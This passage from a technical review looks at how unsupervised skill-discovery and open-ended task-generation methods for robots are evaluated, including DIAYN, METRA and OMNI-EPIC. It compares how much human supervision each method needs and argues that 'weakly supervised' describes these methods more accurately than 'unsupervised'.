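A single fitness function can't score a repertoire, because there is no single task. Researchers mostly measure coverage, distinctness and usefulness in later tasks.

*Coverage* is how much of the possible range the skills reach. For a walking robot, researchers usually divide the ground into squares and count the ones it visits. When Park and colleagues compared METRA with other skill discovery methods, they counted only the squares that the current skills reach. When they compared it with pure exploration methods, they counted every square visited at any time during training, including squares the agent could no longer reach. In both cases, a person decided that position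 on the ground is what matters, so a cheetah that rolls scores as well as one that runs if they cover the same squares.

*Distinctness* is how reliably someone can infer the skill from the behaviour. DIAYN's average reward measures this directly, but it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of labels. The leaning ant reaches that limit, so the reward is best at detecting failure, such as two labels that produce the same behaviour.

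Usefulness in later tasks is the most demanding test of the skills. Researchers usually freeze the skills and train a controller to choose among them. Eysenbach and colleagues had the ant visit five points in order, rewarding it only when it reached each one. The controller picked a new skill every 100 steps, so 1,000 steps required only 10 decisions. It learned the task, while standard methods did poorly. But researchers choose the later tasks, and many of them involve reaching places, which favours skills that move the robot to different locations. A set of skills for a robot hand would need other tests, such as using unfamiliar tools.

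Systems that invent their own tasks also need a way to measure how varied those tasks are. To test OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into a point on a plane and counted how many cells of a grid the points filled. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than versions without the archive or without the prompts about interestingness. The experiment trained no agents and assumed they would learn every task, so it doesn't show whether agents would learn varied behaviour.

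The evidence for that difference is also thin, because each version ran only three times. With so few runs, an exact version of the paper's test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, so the reported p < 0.05 probably depends on an approximation or on pooled runs.

A second measure counted the tasks that agents had learned and that a language model judged interesting. This experiment did train agents, with five runs per version, and OMNI-EPIC scored higher again. But OMNI-EPIC has an advantage on this measure because it also uses a language model to select interesting tasks. Human ratings would be a fairer test.

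### Whether these methods are unsupervised

The methods leave different parts of the work to people.

| Method | Who proposes the tasks | Where the reward comes from | What checks success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A person | A language model | A fitness function written by people |
| DIAYN, METRA | Nobody | A fixed formula | Nothing |
| FoG | Nobody, but a person says what to avoid | METRA's formula and a model's score | Nothing |
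| Language Guided Skill Discovery | Nobody, but a person says what should vary | A formula based on a model's descriptions | Nothing |
| ELLM | A language model | Similarity between the goal and the state | The same similarity |
| RoboGen | A language model | A language model | Mainly the reward itself |
| Agentic Skill Discovery | A language model | A language model | Code from the model, then GPT-4V |
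| OMNI-EPIC | A language model, after three examples | A language model | Code from the model |
| SCALAR | A person sets the goal, and a model lists the skills | A language model | Code from the model |

Methods in which a model proposes the tasks can be called unsupervised because nobody writes a reward or a test for each task. The same general-purpose model can serve many robots, so whatever human effort went into its training is spread over all of them. Methods without a language model also depend on human choices. Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that robots could work out their position from camera images. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues gave DIAYN's classifier only the ant's centre of mass, which improved the ant's navigation.

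One objection is that the supervision has moved from the reward function to the training text, because the model's judgements about what is worth learning come from people. *OMNI* (2023), the predecessor of OMNI-EPIC, explicitly relies on models trained on human data to judge which tasks are interesting. GPT-4 suggests heating soup in a microwave because people do that and write about it. This reliance could also limit what the agent learns, since the model is likely to favour familiar activities and may have few useful suggestions for an agent whose body is unlike any that people have described.

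Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC may be recreating environments from its training data. They searched online and didn't find the same environments, and they argue that the system would be useful even if it were recreating existing ones. They also expect a growing archive to lead the model beyond what people have written, but they haven't tested this.

"Weakly supervised" describes these systems more accurately than "without supervision". They save much labour, since nobody had to write tests for OMNI-EPIC's 16 learned tasks, but they have not shown that an agent can work out for itself what is worth learning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, also concludes that fully autonomous discovery is rare and that most systems still need predefined curricula, demonstrations or explicit rewards.

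A fairer test of discovery would use an unfamiliar body in a world with invented rules, and compare a language model's proposals with METRA's skills. SCALAR ran a small experiment of this kind by changing the game's recipes. When an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, success at collecting diamonds fell to 5.4% under the model's original description. It rose to 86.1% once the model could revise the description using successful episodes. Experience can therefore correct what a model has read about how a world works. The model did not have to learn from experience what to aim for, because people had already chosen the diamond as the goal.
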